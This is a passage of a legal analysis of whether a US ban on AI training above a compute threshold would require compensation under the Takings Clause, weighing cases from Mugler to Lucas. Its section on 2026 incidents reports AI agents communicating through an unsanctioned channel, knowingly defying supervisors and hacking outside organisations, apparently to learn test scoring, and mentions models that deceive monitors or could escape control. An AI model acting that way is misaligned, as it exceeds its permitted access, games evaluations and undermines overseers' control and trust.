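On the reading most favorable to the government, these cases let a legislature forbid any use of property that it reasonably considers harmful, without paying compensation. This is true even if the owner started lawfully before anyone was nearby to harm, the ban takes away more than 90 percent of the property's value, or a milder law might have worked. The legislature can even ban harmless conduct if doing so helps to enforce a wider ban. If courts still applied this version of the rule, a developer would have little chance of compensation for a cap on training unless it could show that the danger was a pretext.

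The decisions are less sweeping than that. In most of them, the owner kept something of value. Mugler was left with a building worth up to $2,500, Hadacheck with land worth up to $60,000, and the cedar owners with their land and timber. The harms were also familiar. Nobody doubted that people got drunk or that kilns produced smoke, although the danger in *Goldblatt* was close to speculative. A developer would dispute that training a large model injures anyone.

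A deeper problem with the reasoning is that a reasonable law may still be one the public should pay for. The owners in the state cases sued under the Due Process Clause, and the Court mostly asked whether the government had acted reasonably. But building a highway is reasonable, and the state must still pay for the land. Harlan answered that a ban on a harmful use acquires nothing for the public, but that answer works well only if judges can distinguish a law that prevents a harm from one that obtains a benefit.

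### Preventing harm and conferring a benefit

The Court began to move away from Harlan's reasoning in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above it, and the city refused permission in order to preserve a landmark. The owner argued that *Hadacheck*, *Miller* and *Goldblatt* were different because they concerned noxious uses, whereas an office tower would be a good thing. Justice William Brennan rejected the distinction, writing that the uses in those cases had been perfectly lawful and the owners had done nothing blameworthy. Justia's *When Property is Taken* explains that the Court now read the cases as upholding laws that were reasonably related to a policy of broad public benefit and applied to all similar property.

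This helped the city, which no longer needed to show that a tower would hurt anyone. But if the old cases had never depended on harm, then preventing harm could not be a complete defense to a takings claim. The Court still relied on *Mugler* when the facts fit, as in *Keystone Bituminous Coal v. DeBenedictis* (1987), which upheld limits on coal mining under buildings.

Justice Antonin Scalia attacked the distinction in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). A state trial court had found that a ban on building near the beach made the owner's land worthless, and had awarded the owner more than $1.2 million. The South Carolina Supreme Court reversed, relying on *Mugler* and the cases that followed it. Scalia replied that whether a law prevents harm or confers a benefit often depends on who is describing it. The building ban could accurately be described as stopping the owner from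 harming the coast or as giving the public a nature preserve at the owner's expense. If the state's choice of words settled the matter, Scalia wrote, the rule would only test whether the legislature had a "stupid staff".

The objection applies easily to AI. A sponsor could say a training ban stops developers from building something dangerous, while a developer could say it gives the public more time for safety research at the expense of the companies whose chips sit idle. Which description sounds right depends partly on whether people think developers were entitled to build such systems.

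Scalia kept a limited role for harm. A state could still leave land worthless without paying if, under the background principles of property and nuisance law, the owner never had the right to the forbidden use. The legislature's own finding of harm was no longer enough. To avoid paying, the state in effect had to show that its new statute forbade only what a court could already have stopped.

In his dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun criticized this exception. Judges of earlier centuries also had to distinguish harm from benefit when they decided that something was a nuisance, and Blackmun asked why modern judges and legislators could not do the same. He also pointed out that the Court in *Miller* had expressly declined to rest its decision on the common law of nuisance. The concept of harm seems to me hardest to do without in this part of the exchange, because Scalia's own exception depends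 on it.

The majority can answer that judges who apply nuisance law are bound by earlier decisions and usually have no budget to protect, while a legislature that defines harm for itself can save money by defining it broadly. This justifies some suspicion of legislative findings, but it doesn't show that courts should look to old nuisance cases to identify new dangers.

Justice John Paul Stevens made that second point in a separate dissent. He argued that property law has to change as people learn that things are dangerous, as they did with asbestos, which was once an ordinary building material. If only dangers that the common law already recognized can justify a ban without payment, legislatures will have to pay to act on new knowledge. Even Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result in *Lucas*, thought nuisance law was too narrow a basis for regulation in a complex society. Their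 concern is especially relevant to large AI training runs, which no court has considered in a nuisance case.

Scholars have tried to give the distinction a firmer starting point. In 1973, Robert Ellickson proposed that courts compare an owner's conduct with what is normal in the community. Under his test, stopping someone from behaving worse than normal prevents a harm, and making someone behave better than normal confers a benefit. The test works for a smoky kiln on a residential street, but it is much less helpful when only a few companies in the world engage in an activity and nobody has settled what is normal.

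Joseph Sax took a different approach in 1964, and the Court drew on it in *Penn Central*. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, recounts that Sax defined property as the value an owner has left after the law has resolved conflicts with other owners. On this view, *Miller* is an easy case, because Virginia was settling a conflict between cedar owners and apple growers and sought nothing for itself. A training ban would look similar if large runs endanger other people. But almost any regulation can be described as settling a conflict between owners, so under this theory the Takings Clause would require compensation for very few regulations.

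### Whether the rule survives

The Court has never overruled *Mugler* or suggested that Kansas should have paid for the brewery. But since *Lucas*, a law is no longer exempt from the Takings Clause merely because it bans a harmful use. Scalia treated the Court's earlier language about harmful uses as an early attempt to explain why the government may reduce the value of property without paying, and said that courts could not use it to tell which laws require payment. Justia concludes that there is no broad exception for noxious uses, only a narrower one for background principles.

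That narrower exception is still categorical, so the government wins without any balancing where it applies. *Per Se Non-Takings* argues that such rules are far more common than the usual account of takings law suggests. Some apply because the owner never had the right in question, as with nuisances. In others, the owner clearly had property but courts deny payment for policy reasons, as when officials destroy a building in an emergency or the government collects a tax. The article shows that firm rules have protected the government as well as owners, although lawyers often assume that such rules favor owners and that balancing favors the government. That history could matter before a Supreme Court that increasingly prefers firm rules.

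This gives the government some hope of winning a training case outright, but little help in doing so. The article finds no single principle behind its examples and acknowledges that apparently clear rules come with conditions and exceptions that bring back the balancing. To use the nuisance category, the government would have to persuade a court that the law already allowed someone to stop a large training run. A statute declaring such runs dangerous would not be enough by itself.

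If the government could not do that, the danger would still count under the Penn Central test, as part of the character of the government's action. A court would most likely apply that test to a cap that left a developer's chips free for inference. It would then have to weigh the evidence of harm against the developer's losses, and with stronger evidence it could leave a larger loss uncompensated.

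## Whether training above a compute threshold counts as a harmful use

A government defending a training ban would have a much shorter record of harm than Kansas had when it banned beer. It would rely on several incidents in 2026, warnings from people who build AI systems, and forecasts about future models. That record is probably enough for a legislature to act on, but it might not satisfy a judge who asked the government to prove that one developer's training run was dangerous.

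### Incidents and warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated on site for six days without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned channel, although OpenAI had meant to isolate each one. About 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

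Other companies have disclosed similar events. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during outside evaluations, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test's setup gave it internet access. These incidents help the government's case because the victims were outsiders, which makes it hard for a developer to argue that what it does on its own machines affects nobody else.

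But the developers were testing models when the break-ins happened, not training them. A cap on new training runs passed that month would not have stopped the tests, and better isolation might have prevented the break-ins. The government could reply that more capable models will be harder to isolate, so the surest precaution is not to train them. It could add that training and use now overlap, because developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

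The developers' own warnings are probably the government's best evidence. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In September, OpenAI had stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, and said this carried a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, so OpenAI would struggle to argue at trial that nobody could reasonably fear large runs.

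Developers can also cite the same proposal. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, and it wants the limits to change as safeguards improve. A company could therefore accept everything in the post and still think a fixed cap of 10^25 operations was a mistake.

Some employees go further than their executives. On November 24, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems could be fixed, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Their worries included models that conceal their reasoning or give human monitors deceptive explanations. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping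 a model internal does not make it safe. That response supports the government's case because it suggests that the danger can begin before release.

Anonymous press accounts carry little weight in a trial, but some employees have expressed similar views under their own names. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, told its sponsors that the most likely outcome of current development was an "existential catastrophe for humanity", the Los Angeles Times reports.

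### Why training might not count as a harm

Training a model means adjusting numbers inside a computer. It can harm outsiders only if someone then runs the model and either the model or its user does something harmful. Developers could argue that the law should punish the harmful act and leave training alone.

The older cases weaken the argument that training itself harms no one. Kansas could close Mugler's brewery even though it hurt nobody until customers drank too much of its beer. The law has also long treated some dangers as harms before anything goes wrong. In *Heeg v. Licht* (1880), New York's highest court held that a store of gunpowder could be a nuisance, depending on its location and quantity, even if its owner was careful. Justice Scalia gave a modern example in *Lucas*, writing that the government could order the removal of a nuclear plant without paying its owner if engineers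 discovered that it stood on an earthquake fault.

A better argument for developers is that the danger is uncertain. People knew what gunpowder did, and geologists can explain what an earthquake might do to a reactor. But researchers still disagree about whether larger training runs will produce systems that escape human control, and the worst outcomes have not happened. Del Schlangen objects in Reason that the Sanders–Casar bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection would also apply to much ordinary safety law, including the removal of Scalia's reactor, so it is not decisive. It is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause to gather evidence.

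Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two critics of predictions about superintelligence, argued more generally in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They took seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they reported that expert reviewers had rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. They still doubted that slowing this progress should be the main defense, and would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse and accidents.

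A developer could cite the work of Kapoor and colleagues to show that informed people reject the case for a ban. But a due process challenge would require showing that support for a ban is irrational, and their work would not show that. They also acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time.

Large runs also have benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) warns of severe damage to innovation, economic growth, national security and free speech, and cites a projection that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. That projection measures investment, which may be very different from public benefit.

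Kapoor and colleagues' discussion of medicine suggests a way to weigh these claims. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If trials are the bottleneck, a short pause in training might delay few cures, although a permanent ban could eventually prevent many.

The legal test determines how much the benefits of a training run matter. In *Mugler*, the jobs and enjoyment that breweries provided did not entitle their owners to payment. In a nuisance case, judges commonly weigh the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of the activity, so a developer would have much more reason to present evidence of benefits to medicine and science.

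### Compute as a measure of danger

A compute threshold assumes that models become more dangerous as developers spend more computation on them. There is good evidence for part of this. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula in 2022 that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of data it learns from, and researchers at Epoch AI corrected the numbers in 2024. If a developer divides its compute efficiently between a larger model and more data, the corrected formula gives approximately:

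avoidable error ∝ C^(−0.18)

Here C is the training compute, and the avoidable error is the part that a larger model and more data could in principle remove. Ten times the compute multiplies this error by 10^(−0.18), or about 0.66, a reduction of roughly a third. Models that predict text better have generally also been better at programming, science and hacking. OpenAI's proposal relies on the same connection, since it would set limits partly by perplexity, another measure of a model's prediction error.

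Compute is much easier to regulate than perplexity. A developer can estimate how much computation a run will need before it starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and the electricity they use. Nobody can measure a model's perplexity until the model exists, which is too late for a law meant to prevent its creation.

A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover models that seem fairly safe. The largest Llama 3.1 model is well above it, and its public release in 2024 has not led to a catastrophe. A weather-forecasting model trained with that much compute would apparently be covered too.

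The threshold would also miss capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Developers can also train a small model on a stronger one's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

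It is hard to choose one compute threshold for every kind of model, as biological models show. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought a biological model might deserve attention at a thousandth of the compute. The Sanders–Casar bill addresses some of these gaps by separately banning systems with listed dangerous traits, however little compute was used to train them.

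A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time, because better methods let developers get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If it keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of eight in two years, and a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10^25 operations to 1.25 × 10^24 to keep out the same level of performance. Across the full range, the two-year factor runs from about 3 to 28.

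Progress may now be faster. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with research. The yearly adjustments in the Sanders–Casar bill could help the threshold keep up. But each reduction would idle more equipment, including equipment bought for runs below the old limit, and so could produce new takings claims.

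### How much imprecision courts accept

The 0.5 percent alcohol limit in *Ruppert* was a better proxy for danger than training compute is. Alcohol makes people drunk, whereas computation is harmless in itself and only tends to accompany the abilities that worry legislators. The alcohol limit also caught every strong drink, along with some weak beer, whereas a compute threshold might miss a dangerous model.

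Courts usually tolerate laws that cover some harmless activities or miss some dangerous ones. In *Purity Extract v. Lynch* (1912), the Supreme Court let Mississippi ban a malt drink that was not intoxicating, because the state could reasonably think that allowing such drinks would make its liquor laws harder to enforce. In *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), it let a town keep all industry out of residential areas, including harmless businesses, and said that a law may include a reasonable margin to make enforcement effective. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), it held that a legislature may deal with a problem one step at a time, so a law may leave some dangers unaddressed.

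The Court was occasionally stricter in the past. In *Weaver v. Palmer Bros.* (1926), it struck down Pennsylvania's ban on shoddy (a material made from recycled cloth) in bedding, because sterilization would have removed the health risk. A developer could similarly argue that testing and secure facilities make a ban on training unnecessary. But modern courts would be unlikely to follow *Weaver*, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards work as reliably as sterilization. The 2026 incidents make that difficult to show.

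Most of these cases concern whether a broad law is valid, not whether the government must pay. *Ruppert* rejected a takings claim, but *Lucas* has since weakened it on that point. To use the exception for background principles, the government would have to show that the claimant had no right to carry out its own run. It could not do this for a harmless weather model by pointing out that other large models are dangerous. A broad threshold could therefore be valid and still require the government to compensate some of the developers it covers.

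### Lingle v. Chevron and laws that may not work

Developers would want to argue that a training cap will fail, perhaps because better algorithms will make it obsolete or foreign companies will keep training. The Supreme Court largely removed such arguments from takings law in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005).

In 1997, Hawaii limited the rent that oil companies could charge dealers who leased gas stations from them. The state hoped to keep gasoline prices down by protecting independent dealers. Chevron sued, relying on a statement in *Agins v. City of Tiburon* (1980) that a zoning law is a taking if it "does not substantially advance legitimate state interests". The trial judge heard an economist from each side and found Chevron's more persuasive. The court ruled that the cap was a taking because it would not lower prices, and the Ninth Circuit agreed.

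The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that whether a law achieves its purpose does not show how heavily it burdens an owner or how it distributes that burden. An owner may lose very little to a pointless rule and be ruined by an effective one. Chevron had agreed that it expected an adequate return on its stations despite the cap. O'Connor also thought courts were poorly suited to choosing between experts who disagree about whether an economic regulation works.

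A developer can still challenge the law as irrational under the Due Process Clause, but it would probably lose. Under the deferential rational-basis standard, the Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a legislature may act on "rational speculation" without evidence. The warnings and incidents of 2026 provide considerably more support than speculation. Even if the developer won, a court would usually block enforcement of the law rather than order payment for a taking.

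Under *Lingle*, a law is not a taking merely because it fails to work, and by the same reasoning the government cannot defeat a takings claim merely by showing that the law works. The government could prove that a cap would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe and still have to pay, if the law placed too much of the cost on a few owners. Judges would still hear evidence about danger when they considered nuisance law or the character of the government's action, and they may find it hard to separate how serious a danger is from how well the law addresses it.

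### What Congress could say in its findings

Congress often begins a statute with findings, which state the facts it relied on. Deferential due process review does not require them, but they can influence a takings case. In *Keystone*, the Supreme Court gave weight to Pennsylvania's findings about the damage that coal mining does to the land and buildings above it, which helped show that the state was protecting the public. After *Lucas*, findings alone cannot decide the matter, so their value depends largely on the evidence behind them.

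Sanders's data center moratorium bill shows how findings can weaken a safety argument. The U.S. Senate text begins with ten entries meant to show that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophe. One gives the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. But six of the ten mention the replacement of workers, and five state a particular businessman's wealth. Among other conditions for ending the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws to share AI companies' wealth with the public and to ensure that new data centers create union jobs. A developer would cite all this as evidence that Congress wanted to benefit the public at the companies' expense.

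The same bill records that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would support slowing down if other countries did too. A ban in the United States alone would not meet that condition. Legislators could use findings to explain why an American ban would reduce the danger anyway, or to connect the ban to agreements with other countries.

Public opposition to data centers would add little to the argument for a compute cap. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that in November 2026 voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures restricting data centers, and that they worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Noise is a traditional nuisance, but a data center can be as loud when answering requests as when training a model.

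The most useful findings would explain why the danger begins during training or internal testing, before release, why Congress chose 10^25 operations, which harmless models it expected the ban to cover, and why licensing or safety tests would not be enough. Congress could also exempt runs that developers show to be safe. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise. Such an exemption would make the ban easier to defend as a response to danger and would remove some of the strongest takings claims.

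The evidence should also be current and open to challenge. When Sanders's office announced the superintelligence bill on September 3, it said no major AI company had taken meaningful steps to honor its promises to pause if its technology became unsafe, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI's later account of its September pause makes that statement doubtful as a finding today. Hearings would help more than press reports. After the Axios story, Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Their sworn testimony would be much stronger evidence than anonymous quotations, especially if members of Congress also questioned researchers who disagreed.

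If a ban exempted federal agencies, developers would argue that Congress objected to who was conducting large training runs, not to the danger of the runs themselves. Congress might reasonably answer, for example, that military laboratories have stricter security, but it would need evidence that those laboratories could contain the models better than the companies had.

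## When a regulation goes too far: Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon and its conflict with Mugler

Even if a court accepted that large training runs are dangerous, a developer could argue that its losses from a ban are so large that the government must compensate it. Under *Mugler*, the size of the loss did not matter once the state had a genuine safety purpose. Thirty-five years later, in *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon*, a dispute over the coal under a house, the Supreme Court said that the size of the loss did matter. The Court has never fully explained how the two decisions fit together, and some developers' claims would depend on the answer.

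### The coal under the Mahons' house

In 1878, the Pennsylvania Coal Company sold the surface of a lot in Pennsylvania's anthracite region and kept the right to remove all the coal underneath. The buyer accepted the risk that the ground would sink and waived any claim for damage. Mr. and Mrs. Mahon later held the lot under the same deed.

In 1921, Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which banned anthracite mining that made the ground sink under homes, public buildings, streets and other structures. It exempted thinly populated townships. It also exempted land where one company owned both the surface and the coal, unless a neighbor's developed property was within 150 feet. When Pennsylvania Coal notified the Mahons that it would soon mine under their house, they sued to stop it. The trial court refused because it thought the Act unconstitutional as applied to this deed, but the state's highest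 court ruled for the Mahons.

In *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon et al* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the company, and only Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes began by conceding much of *Mugler*. Government "hardly could go on" if it had to pay for every loss of value caused by a new law, so owners hold some values subject to an implied limit. But Holmes wrote that this limit must have limits of its own, or the Constitution's protection of property and contracts would disappear. One fact to consider is how much value the owner loses. When the loss reaches a certain size, in most cases if not all, the government must use eminent domain and pay.

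Holmes then compared the public's interest with the company's loss. The case concerned a single private house, and damage to such a house is not a public nuisance even if other houses suffer similar damage. The exemption for companies that owned the surface suggested that the public interest was limited. Safety did not require a ban, because a warning would let people leave, and the company had given one. But the company's loss was great, because Pennsylvania treated the right to remove the surface's support as a separate and valuable interest in land.

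The state and the city of Scranton had also taken part in the case, so Holmes also considered mining under streets. If a city had bought only the surface of a street, it could not get the support underneath without paying for it. Coal is valuable only if someone can mine it at a profit, so making profitable mining impracticable has nearly the same effect as taking the coal. Holmes concluded that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking".

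Holmes called whether a regulation goes too far a question of degree and gave no percentage. The Act banned only mining that made certain structures sink, so Justia overstates its reach in describing it as preventing the companies from exercising any mining rights whatever. The company argued, more modestly, that artificial supports would cost more than the coal they replaced. The Court refused to enforce the Act against the company but did not order Pennsylvania to pay for the coal.

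Holmes's closing argument could help a developer. Holmes assumed that Pennsylvania faced an emergency serious enough to justify buying the coal, and said the underlying question was who should bear the cost of dealing with it.

The facts of *Mahon* would help a developer less. The lot's original buyer had agreed to bear the risk of mining, but the people a training ban would protect have made no such agreement with AI companies. A warning also allowed the Mahons to leave their house before the ground sank, but a warning would do little to protect the public from an AI system that escaped control.

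Holmes also had to distinguish recent decisions upholding rent controls in Washington and New York. He wrote that those laws were temporary and that an impartial board made sure landlords received reasonable rent. A pause on training might be temporary too, but developers would receive nothing while it lasted.

### Average reciprocity of advantage

The Court had already upheld a Pennsylvania law that made each coal company leave a pillar of coal along its boundary with the next mine, in *Plymouth Coal v. Pennsylvania* (1914). If one mine closed and filled with water, the two pillars together would protect the workers next door. Holmes wrote that this law, unlike the Kohler Act, protected a company's own employees and secured "an average reciprocity of advantage". Each company gave up some coal but gained protection from the coal its neighbor had to leave.

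Suppose a town bars the owners of ten houses on a street from adding a third floor. Each owner loses $20,000 in potential value but gains $25,000 because the neighbors can no longer block the light. Each comes out $5,000 ahead, so the law in effect compensates them. If the town imposed the limit on only one house, its owner would lose $20,000 and get nothing back, while the neighbors enjoyed the light.

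*Per Se Non-Takings* notes that parts of *Mahon* suggest a simple economic test. Under it, a court would compare owners' positions before and after a law, and would order the government to pay a claimant who had not gained an average reciprocity of advantage. Such a test would make most safety laws expensive. Mugler, for example, gained little from the closing of other breweries because he could no longer sell beer himself.

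### Brandeis's dissent

Brandeis thought *Mugler* decided the case. Like Harlan, he thought that a restriction protecting the public from danger is not a taking, because the state acquires nothing. In his view, a harmless use can become dangerous as conditions change, and the state must lift the restriction if the danger later passes. He wrote that if mining released poisonous gas, nobody would doubt that the state could stop it without buying the coalfields, and he saw no reason to treat sinking ground differently.

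He also rejected Holmes's account of the Act's purpose. A law can serve the public even if it gives some private owners a windfall. A warning might save the Mahons, but it would hardly protect everyone who used Scranton's streets, schools and railroad stations. The deed did not matter either, because a contract between two private parties cannot limit the state's power to protect other people.

Brandeis also disputed how Holmes had measured the loss. Holmes had looked at the coal the company could not mine, all of which it had lost. Brandeis would have compared the value of that coal with the value of the whole property, including the surface and the coal the company could still remove. Otherwise owners could defeat regulation by dividing their land on paper. For example, an owner could sell the space more than 100 feet above the ground, and the buyer could claim that a height limit had destroyed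 the entire purchase. Brandeis added that the company had offered no evidence of what share of its property the Act affected.

On reciprocity, Brandeis distinguished laws that confer benefits from laws that prevent harm. If a state makes landowners pay for a drainage system, it may have to show that they benefit from it. But if it stops them from endangering others, they are entitled to no benefit beyond "the advantage of living and doing business in a civilized community". The government could use nearly the same language to defend a training ban.

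### Keystone and the 2 percent

In 1966 Pennsylvania tried again with a law on bituminous coal, the softer kind found in the west of the state. The law protected existing homes, public buildings and cemeteries, and regulators generally required companies to leave half the coal beneath them. Companies also had to repair any damage or pay for it, even though earlier surface owners had typically waived such claims, mostly between 1890 and 1920.

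The U.S. Supreme Court's *Keystone Bituminous v. DeBenedictis* (1987) upheld the law by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, gave two reasons why *Mahon* did not control. The new law served the public, as shown by the legislature's detailed findings and the absence of an exemption for companies that owned the surface. The companies had also failed to show a large enough loss. In the 13 mines for which the Court had figures, they had to leave about 27 million tons out of 1.46 billion:

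27 million ÷ 1.46 billion ≈ 1.8 percent

The share was 1 percent or less at seven of the mines and 9.4 percent at the worst affected mine. The companies did not claim that the law had made any mine unprofitable. They argued that the 27 million tons were a separate piece of property and that the state had taken all of it. Stevens replied, much as Brandeis had, that on this theory a rule requiring houses to be set back from the road would be a taking of the front yard.

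The majority denied that *Mahon* had overruled *Mugler*. It pointed out that Holmes had joined the unanimous decision in *Miller v. Schoene*, the cedar tree case, only a few years after *Mahon*. In a footnote, it added that Holmes had never disputed Brandeis's claim that a state may stop a public nuisance without paying, and had only denied that the Kohler Act did so. The majority said the new law's purpose weighed heavily against finding a taking, but it also relied on the small loss and did not hold that preventing harm was enough by itself.

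In dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the differences between the two coal laws "verge on the trivial". The Kohler Act's preamble had also described public dangers, including wrecked streets, broken gas and water systems and deaths. Rehnquist argued that a public purpose cannot excuse the government from paying, because the Constitution requires a public purpose before the government may take property at all. He accepted an exception for laws against nuisances, but only if they had narrow purposes and left the owner something of value. In his view, the 1966 law did not qualify, because it was also meant to protect the tax base and encourage development, and it left the companies with no use for the 27 million tons.

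Rehnquist was more persuasive about the history, since the Kohler Act's preamble makes it hard to conclude that the law served only private interests. Stevens's point about the size of the loss is more convincing. A company that can still mine about 98 percent of its coal has not lost much, and almost any regulation looks like a total loss if the owner counts only the part the law restricts as the property.

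A developer would face the same difficulty if it claimed that a cap had taken its "right to train above 10^25 operations". A court that followed *Keystone* would compare the loss with the value of something larger, such as the whole data center. That part of *Keystone* may be vulnerable, because *Per Se Non-Takings* reads *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) as favorable to dividing property into smaller pieces, although the remarks the paper relies on were not necessary to the decision.

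*Keystone* also shows the risk of suing too early. The coal companies challenged the law itself before proving how it had affected any particular mine, and Stevens said this left them with "an uphill battle." A developer that sued on the day a ban passed, without records of canceled runs and idle chips, would have the same problem.

### Three ways to fit the cases together

Brandeis resolved the conflict by treating the prevention of harm as a complete defense. *Mugler* would then govern every law that protects the public from a real danger, however much the owner loses, and *Mahon* would apply only to laws that mainly shift value from one private party to another. This reading fits Holmes's remarks about a single house and explains why he could join *Miller*, but it fits poorly with his discussion of city streets, in which the public had an obvious interest. It is also hard to reconcile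 with *Lucas*, where the Court refused to let a legislature's findings of harm excuse a total loss of land value.

Another solution is to weigh the harm a regulation prevents against the owner's loss. On this view, *Mahon* involved a large loss and a weak public interest, while *Keystone* involved a small loss and a strong one. A serious danger can justify a larger loss, but the loss always matters. *Goldblatt* suggested this approach, and Stevens wrote in *Keystone* that courts must weigh private and public interests. But nobody can say in advance how much danger justifies a given loss.

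The remaining solution limits the defense to conduct that resembles a nuisance, as *Lucas* does for land left worthless. For other conduct, a public purpose makes the law valid but does not excuse the government from paying compensation. Rehnquist took a similar position in his *Keystone* dissent, but he would have required compensation whenever a law wiped out all of a property's value, even if the law prevented a nuisance. The *Lucas* majority cited his dissent but allowed a nuisance law to leave land worthless without compensation.

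According to *Per Se Non-Takings*, some lower courts rule for the government without any balancing once they find that a regulation matches nuisance law, while others seem to treat preventing harm as one factor among several.

To see where the approaches differ, suppose Congress permanently bans training runs above 10^25 operations. Three companies each own a data center that was worth $10 billion before the ban. Company A trains general-purpose AI agents, and its site is still worth $6 billion for inference. Company B trains similar agents, but its remote site is poorly suited to anything except training and is now worth only $1 billion. Company C has a site like B's and suffers the same loss, but it trains only weather models. The government has good evidence that agents like A's and B's could escape control, but none that C's models are dangerous.

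| Role of harm prevention | A: agents, 40% loss | B: agents, 90% loss | C: weather, 90% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defense | No payment | No payment | No payment |
| Weighed against the loss | Probably no payment | Uncertain | Strong claim |
| Defense only for nuisance-like conduct | Probably no payment | No payment if the run resembles a nuisance; otherwise a strong claim | Strong claim |

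Company A's takings claim probably fails under every approach, because owners have often had to bear losses of 40 percent. Company C's claim fails only if preventing harm is a complete defense, since the government could then defend the ban's breadth as it defended the ban on weak beer in *Ruppert*.

Company B's case is the hardest. If the court weighs harm against loss, the government can use evidence of danger that falls short of proving a nuisance. If only nuisance-like conduct counts, B's claim may depend entirely on whether a court could have stopped its run without a statute. In *Lucas*, the U.S. Supreme Court said judges should consider how serious the harm would be, how valuable the activity is and how well it suits its location, and how easily the owner or the government could avoid the harm. It added that an activity is usually lawful if similar owners have long engaged in it, although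 new knowledge can change that. B would point out that no court had stopped a large training run and that better isolation might contain its agents. The government would reply that the break-ins of 2026 were the kind of new knowledge the Court meant.

Weighing harm against loss fits *Keystone* best and reserves *Lucas*'s strict rule for total losses. But *Keystone* had a bare majority, and it quoted the test from *Agins* that the Court abandoned in *Lingle*. The present Court could choose the nuisance approach instead.

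### Whether a ban on every rival protects developers

A training ban would apply to all American developers, so the government could argue that each gains from the others' restraint. This argument has some merit. A general ban would have reduced the competitive disadvantage to OpenAI of its September pause, because its domestic rivals would have had to stop too.

Suppose two developers share $20 billion in annual profits before training costs, and each would spend $5 billion to train its next model. If neither trains, each makes $10 billion. If only one trains, it captures $16 billion and keeps $11 billion after paying for training, while its rival makes $4 billion. If both train, they split the profits evenly and keep $5 billion each. Each company does better by training, whatever the other does. But a ban that binds both would raise each company's profit from $5 billion to $10 billion,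 which is an unusually clear case of reciprocal advantage.

The result depends on the assumption that better models only move customers from one company to another. If better models also doubled total profits to $40 billion, each developer would keep $15 billion after training, and the ban would cost each $5 billion. Developers invest as heavily as they do partly because they expect the market to grow, so most would probably deny that a ban left them better off.

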